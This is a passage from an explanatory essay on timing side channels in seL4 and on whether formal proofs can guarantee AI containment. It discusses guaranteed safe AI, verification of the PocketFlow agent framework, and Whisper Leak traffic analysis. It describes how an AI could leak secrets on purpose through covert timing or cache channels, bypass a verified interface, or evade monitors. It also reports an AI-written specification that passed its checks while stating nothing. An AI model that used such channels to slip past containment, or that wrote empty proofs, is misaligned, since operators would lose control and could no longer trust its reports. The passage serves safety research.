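| DM3730 (Arm) | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 (Arm) | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| iMX.6 (Arm) | 2011 | 2,100 | Not measured | 12 |
| Exynos4412 (Arm) | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

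Instruction-based scheduling removed almost all of the leak on the oldest chip but reduced it only sixfold on the newest. Complexity seems to matter more than age, since the method worked less well on the Intel chip of 2007 than on the simpler Arm chips of 2010 and 2011. On the Exynos, an interrupt due after exactly 100,000 instructions arrived as much as 120 cycles late, and the delay depended on how the other program had used the cache.

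Even with colouring, every chip still leaked more than chance could explain. On the Exynos, part of the leak came from the translation lookaside buffer, which colouring does not divide. Flushing the buffer lowered the rate from 27 to 25 bits per second, and the researchers could not find the source of the rest.

Cock and colleagues also tested a mitigator-like defence against a remote attack on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The attacker had to use the server's response time to tell which of two encrypted messages the server had received, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Against the unprotected version, an attacker on an adjacent machine was almost always right, and one 12,000 kilometres away across the internet was right 63% of the time after a single observation. OpenSSL's own constant-time repair reduced the nearby attacker's success to 62%. The mitigator-like defence,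 which delayed each response until a set time, reduced it to 57%.

The delay added about 10 microseconds to each response, compared with 60 for the constant-time code, and used less of the processor. But the single-threaded server dropped packets that arrived while it was waiting. It began to drop them at 1,400 packets a second, while the unprotected server handled 3,000. This was an extreme test, because the server did nothing except encryption and could not use the waiting time for other work.

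### How far can a measured rate be trusted?

The study's leak rates depend on how they were measured. One measurement of the AM3358 with cache colouring found a leak of 5 bits per second. When the researchers used the processor's cycle counter to record the same programs' progress, they measured 2,900 bits per second on the same chip with the same defence. A tiny difference in timing sometimes decided whether a loop ended at once or ran one more time, which made the difference easy to detect.

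They also came across a channel that nobody had reported. On Arm chips, the cycle counter missed a cycle whenever the processor mispredicted a branch, and these missed cycles could carry 1,100 bits per second. The kernel can close the channel by giving each program a virtual counter, but only after somebody has noticed it.

More data does not remove this uncertainty. Cock and colleagues calculated that they would need 32,000 samples for each possible signal to detect a channel of 10 bits per second, and slower channels need more. Capacity is also an average. If a program takes unusually long for one secret in a million, it leaks very little on average but reveals that secret completely. Cock and colleagues therefore also calculated a worst-case measure for the OpenSSL attack.

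A measured rate is therefore evidence about one channel, used in one way on one machine. It gives no upper limit on leakage through channels the testers did not know about, and the 2025 Revizor tests and the 2026 disclosures show that researchers keep finding new ones.

Defenders of rate limits can argue that people have to run systems now. The proof of time protection covers only one core and domains that never communicate, which describes few useful systems. Cock and colleagues say they can't be certain, but they think the small leaks they measured may be tolerable in a shared cloud, where programs leak by accident and usually more slowly than the test program, which was designed to leak.

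This is a reasonable basis for a decision if the designer also limits how useful the leaked information is. If a system replaces a 256-bit key every minute, a leak of one bit per second reveals at most 60 bits of each key. But the limit on the leak rate has to cover all the channels together, and measurement can't establish that it does. A mitigator can establish such a limit for the timing of a program's outputs if it controls every path by which they leave.

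## What do these omissions mean for guarantees of AI containment?

A mitigator limits what the timing of a program's outputs can reveal, but only if every output passes through it. Containing an AI system depends on a similar condition. *Containment* means preventing the system from causing effects its operators have not permitted, whatever it tries to do. Some researchers want to prove containment mathematically, but their proofs do not cover anything that the models of operating systems and processors leave out.

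### Safe relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the general approach. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its environment;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

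Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a 1,000-litre tank that must never overflow. Water enters at 10 litres a second, and the AI sends the command to close the valve when the tank holds 950 litres. If the valve closes instantly in the world model, the verifier can prove the system safe. But if a busy operating system delays the command by six seconds, another 60 litres flow in and the tank overflows.

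The definition of guaranteed safe AI tries to exclude such cases. It requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to overapproximate them conservatively. An overapproximation includes everything that can really happen, and possibly more:

real behaviours ⊆ behaviours of the world model.

If every behaviour in the model is safe, every real behaviour is too. The tank model could allow any delay up to four seconds, and the water would then never rise above 990 litres. Somebody must then show that the real delay never exceeds four seconds, which requires a bound on execution time and an analysis of scheduling. A model that allowed any delay at all would be true of every computer, but the tank would overflow in some of the model's runs and the proof would fail.

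A model can represent resource exhaustion by letting any request for memory or disk space fail. With such a model, a verifier may still be able to prove that the AI never opens a forbidden file, but it can't prove that an alarm always reaches the log, because the model includes runs in which the disk is full.

Leaks need a different kind of caution, because adding behaviours to a model does not make it conservative about secrets. The specification that let a function return any integer included every real behaviour of the function that returned a secret. To be conservative about leaks, a model has to let an observer see at least as much as a real observer could:

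equal observations in the model ⇒ equal observations in reality.

Leakage contracts and seL4's touched-address sets both work on this principle. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for it, since their safety specifications may include *hyperproperties*, which compare several runs. But the modeller still has to know what an observer can measure. Even a careful modeller could have left out clock frequency before anyone had thought of it as a source of leaks.

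One of their own examples shows how easily an unproved property can become an assumption. In it, an AI allocates a data centre's computing power among several customers, and the world model includes "tenant isolation". Nobody has proved that the hardware data centres use prevents leaks between tenants through timing. The theorem behind seL4's time protection covers only a single core.

### Can uncertainty make up for a missing effect?

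Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to be imperfect and want them to include their own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, this gives 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. The formula is useful for occasional errors whose rate somebody can estimate. Omitting a cache from the model is a different sort of error because it affects every step, so an AI that discovered a channel through the cache could use it at any time.

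The proposal also includes monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong and, if they find any, hand control to a trustworthy backup. Such a monitor might notice that the valve is closing late. It is less likely to notice an information leak, because the leak may not affect anything the monitor checks. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. Proving that the backup will do this in time requires timing bounds, as it does for any other hard real-time system.

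Proponents of such guarantees answer critics who think the world is too complex to model by arguing that a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable answer for plans that depend on predicting the world. It is weaker for covert channels, because an attacker can use trial and error to find one that works, while a defender has to account for all of them. Proponents also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. seL4's published list of assumptions supports this point, although such a list can include only what its writers have thought of.

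### Proving the framework instead of the AI

An AI agent usually acts through an *agentic framework*, ordinary software that turns the AI's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of this framework and assumes nothing about the AI's training, goals or ability. This approach avoids most of the work of modelling the world.

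A containment framework written in the verification language Dafny can represent the AI as a method with no body that may return any value of type `Action`. The verifier must therefore show that the framework behaves correctly whatever the AI chooses. seL4's proofs treat user programs similarly.

At each step, the AI issues an action a in state s. The framework responds with a *boundary event* e, which represents an effect on the outside world, and moves to state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable. If the AI asks for something forbidden, the framework rejects the request and produces an event with no effect. In words, the theorem is:

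- **If** an abstract model of the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions,
- **and** every step of a more detailed model matches an abstract step with the same action and a corresponding event, so that the policy carries over,
- **then** the detailed model obeys the policy at every step, whatever strategy the AI follows.

For any run of the detailed model, the proof builds the matching abstract run one step at a time. The first condition covers every sequence of actions, including the one in this run.

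Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, through an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps. For example, if the workspace is `/work`, the only approved tool is `search`, and the agent asks to read `/work/notes`, read `/private/plan` and call `delete`, the framework permits only the first request. Moon and Varshney compiled the verified code to Python and tested it on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

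The policy is a safety property, so even a framework that rejected every request would satisfy it. The limit on steps does not limit time or memory, so one approved tool call could run for hours or fill the disk.

### Does every effect pass through the interface?

The theorem is about a model of the framework. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney assume *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every external effect the AI can cause passes through the verified interface and is represented in the model as an event. Direct network access or an exploitable bug in the Python runtime, the kernel or the hardware would violate this assumption. The trusted computing base also includes the policy itself, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's choice to the framework.

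They state that the detailed model does not cover concurrency, side channels, timing or hardware behaviour, and they compare this with seL4's assumption that the hardware works. They recommend combining the framework with a *sandbox*, which restricts the whole agent process at the operating-system level, but they warn that sandboxes also have unproved parts. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026 that had existed for nearly a decade and could give an ordinary program full privileges.

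On shared hardware, effect exclusivity is false if "external effect" includes everything another program can detect. An agent changes the contents of caches and uses memory, power and processor time just by running, and PocketFlow's model has no events for these effects. If the term covers only files, tools and network messages, engineers can make the assumption true with careful isolation, but the theorem then guarantees nothing about other effects. The narrower reading suits the failures that Moon and Varshney mainly want to prevent, such as unauthorised payments and deleted databases.

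Leaving out concurrency can undermine even a limit on file access. PocketFlow's policy checks whether the text of a file's path starts with the workspace's path, but the operating system decides which file the path refers to. If another program can change which file that is between the check and the read, the check may no longer be valid. Amazon's DNS automation failed in 2025 for a similar reason, when a program relied on an outdated check.

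The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is to run any command, the policy restricts little. Moon and Varshney therefore want designers to give AI agents a short list of specific actions.

The theorem covers every action that any AI could choose, so it holds however capable the AI is. But it assumes that no effect bypasses the interface, and that assumption does depend on capability, because a more capable AI may be better at finding an effect that does. Those who describe the guarantee as independent of the AI's capability accept that an AI could exploit a difference between the model and the running system, but argue that engineers can look for such differences and repair them.

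### Which guarantees survive?

What the omissions do to a guarantee depends on what it promises:

| Guarantee | Example | If the model omits timing and resources | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on modelled actions | The agent never calls an unapproved tool | It usually still holds | Hardware and runtime work as assumed; checks stay valid until the action happens |
| Secrecy | Outsiders cannot learn what the agent has read | It may fail although every action is permitted | The model includes everything an outsider can observe |
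| Availability | The agent stops within one second of an operator's command | It has no proof | Bounds on execution time, enough memory and a suitable schedule |

Limits on actions are robust because a delay does not turn an approved tool into an unapproved one. If memory runs out, the framework may crash, but this does not lead to tool calls unless the system responds by restarting the agent without the framework. The main danger is hardware that departs from its specified behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Rowhammer, for example, can change memory without a permitted write.

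Proving that a system enforces a policy such as PocketFlow's would not prove secrecy, even if every action took the same time. The policy applies to each run separately, while noninterference is defined by comparing runs. An AI that has read a secret file can choose between two permitted actions based on the secret, and either choice satisfies the policy. The theorem can therefore rule out sending the file to an unapproved address without showing that someone who sees only the approved actions learns nothing about the file. Timing and shared hardware add further channels.

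Availability matters for containment because people may rely on being able to monitor or stop an AI. PocketFlow's step limit eventually ends a run if every step finishes. An operator who must stop the agent within a second also needs to know how long a tool call can block the framework, whether the stop command will get processor time, and whether the monitor can run out of memory. A kernel such as seL4 can give the monitor its own memory and processor budget, but current versions lack a valid bound on the kernel's execution time.

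### What AI services already reveal

Published measurements of chat services show that leaks of this sort occur in practice. Most services *stream* their replies, sending each *token* (a word or part of a word) or small group of tokens as soon as the model has produced it. Encryption hides the words but keeps their length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone who could see only this encrypted traffic could tell what a user was asking about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about one topic, the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to 28 language models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and the time between packets.

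For 17 of the 28 models, a classifier was projected to find at least a fifth of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on it. This projection extrapolates from a smaller test on a single topic, and real traffic could be easier or harder to classify. For most models, packet sizes revealed much more than timing did.

McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini. The scores measure how well a classifier separated the topic from other traffic, with 100% meaning perfectly:

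| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or found that sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models they tried. OpenAI and Microsoft have added text of random length to their streamed replies. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the current attack impractical, although better attacks could change that. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate would give stronger protection, but it would use more bandwidth and delay replies.

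Timing can also reveal information without packet sizes. Some services save time with methods that produce predictable words faster than surprising ones. Carlini and Nasr's *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) reports that these differences in speed let an observer on the network predict a conversation's topic and, in more restricted settings, the exact message. McDonald and Bar Or summarise other research showing that when a service reused stored results, a customer could learn about other people's prompts from the faster replies. This resembles a leak through a processor's cache, but it happens in the service's own software.

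In all these cases, users could receive the correct replies and the encryption could work as designed. A functional model that described only the text of each reply would not represent the leak. These leaks were also accidental and observed by outsiders, whereas a containment proof has to allow for an AI that leaks on purpose. Such an AI chooses its own words, so it has some control over the length and timing of its replies.

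### Including the hardware in the proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proofs of containment must extend to the hardware. It calls for computers that run a program only if there is a proof that it meets the required specification. No AI, however intelligent, could then do what the proofs show to be impossible. The paper presents this as the only way to guarantee control of an AI more capable than people.

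"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases part of its argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. The paper infers that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But the theorem only covers what follows from the axioms, and they may not describe the computer accurately. If they are too weak, a property may have no proof even though no real chip can violate it. If they leave out the cache, a secrecy property may have a proof even though a real chip violates it, as can happen with seL4's confidentiality theorem.

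Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that their plan needs precise formal models of both the hardware and the attacker. One open problem they list is how to bound the error in treating a physical device as a computation. Another is how to prove that a device would detect every physically possible attack, using sensors for temperature, electromagnetic fields, pressure and so on, and then erase its keys. This defence protects secrecy but can reduce availability because, as they point out, an attacker could trigger it deliberately to put the device out of action.

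The demand that proofs include hardware fits the evidence from Spectre and later attacks, but nobody has shown how to meet it for a modern server.

Critics doubt that anyone can model the relevant parts of the world. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that one proposal involving DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. This objection is strongest when safety depends on biology or human behaviour. It is weaker for caches and schedulers, because people design them and engineers with access to the plans can describe them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

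Another objection does apply to computers, which is that a proof about a design is of little use unless the machine being used matches that design. It might not match because of a manufacturing defect or deliberate tampering, and a customer of an online AI service can't inspect the machine at all. Tamper-detecting hardware is meant to help, but it is still an open problem.

One reply to the general scepticism is that engineers can design new systems that make proofs possible, instead of verifying every existing one. The `fence.t` instruction and the Pancake language provide some support for this reply. Such designs give up some speed or flexibility, so the reply is more convincing for a small computer that checks an AI's actions than for the large machines that run the AI.

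### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs used to take so much work that few projects attempted them, but AI is changing this quickly. In the November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported results for *vericoding*, in which an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% over the previous year.

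By 2026, AI was writing proofs about whole systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify the xv6 kernel in months. seL4's first proof had taken many person-years, although the two kernels and their theorems differ. Moon and Varshney used two of Anthropic's Claude models to write the specifications, models and proofs for two PocketFlow applications. Dafny checked each path through the applications in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

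Much of the delay to time protection in seL4 comes from proof work, such as showing that thousands of lines of existing code preserve a new invariant. AI should reduce the effort this takes, and designers may then be able to include properties that they used to leave out because proving them was too much work.

Checking what the theorems state matters more as proofs become easier to produce. One of Moon and Varshney's two applications retrieves documents, but their standard policy had a field for tools called and none for documents read. When the AI could see the application's code, it left the list of tool calls empty. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no calls were recorded. The specification passed Dafny and all three automatic checks meant to catch weak specifications. When the AI could not see the code, it recorded each document as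 a tool call, so the theorem did restrict which documents the agent could read.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's first crash theorem was similarly empty until they noticed the mistake. Someone who knows the application can find an empty list by reading the specification, but a missing clock or cache is harder to spot.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for AI safety work. One reason is that developers who built only AI tools for verified software, and gave up generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. Containment verification avoids this problem because it puts a proved framework around a capable AI. Moon and Varshney present it as an addition to other safety methods.

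More work on proofs cannot reveal facts about hardware that its makers keep secret. An AI cannot deduce from the instruction set how long an Arm processor takes to execute an instruction, or what an undocumented prefetcher does. Somebody has to disclose those facts or measure them, perhaps with AI's help.

For open processors such as CVA6, the design files already contain many of the details that functional models omit, so proofs could cover hardware timing if they took less work. Engineers would still have to measure power use, heat and disturbed memory cells on the manufactured chip.
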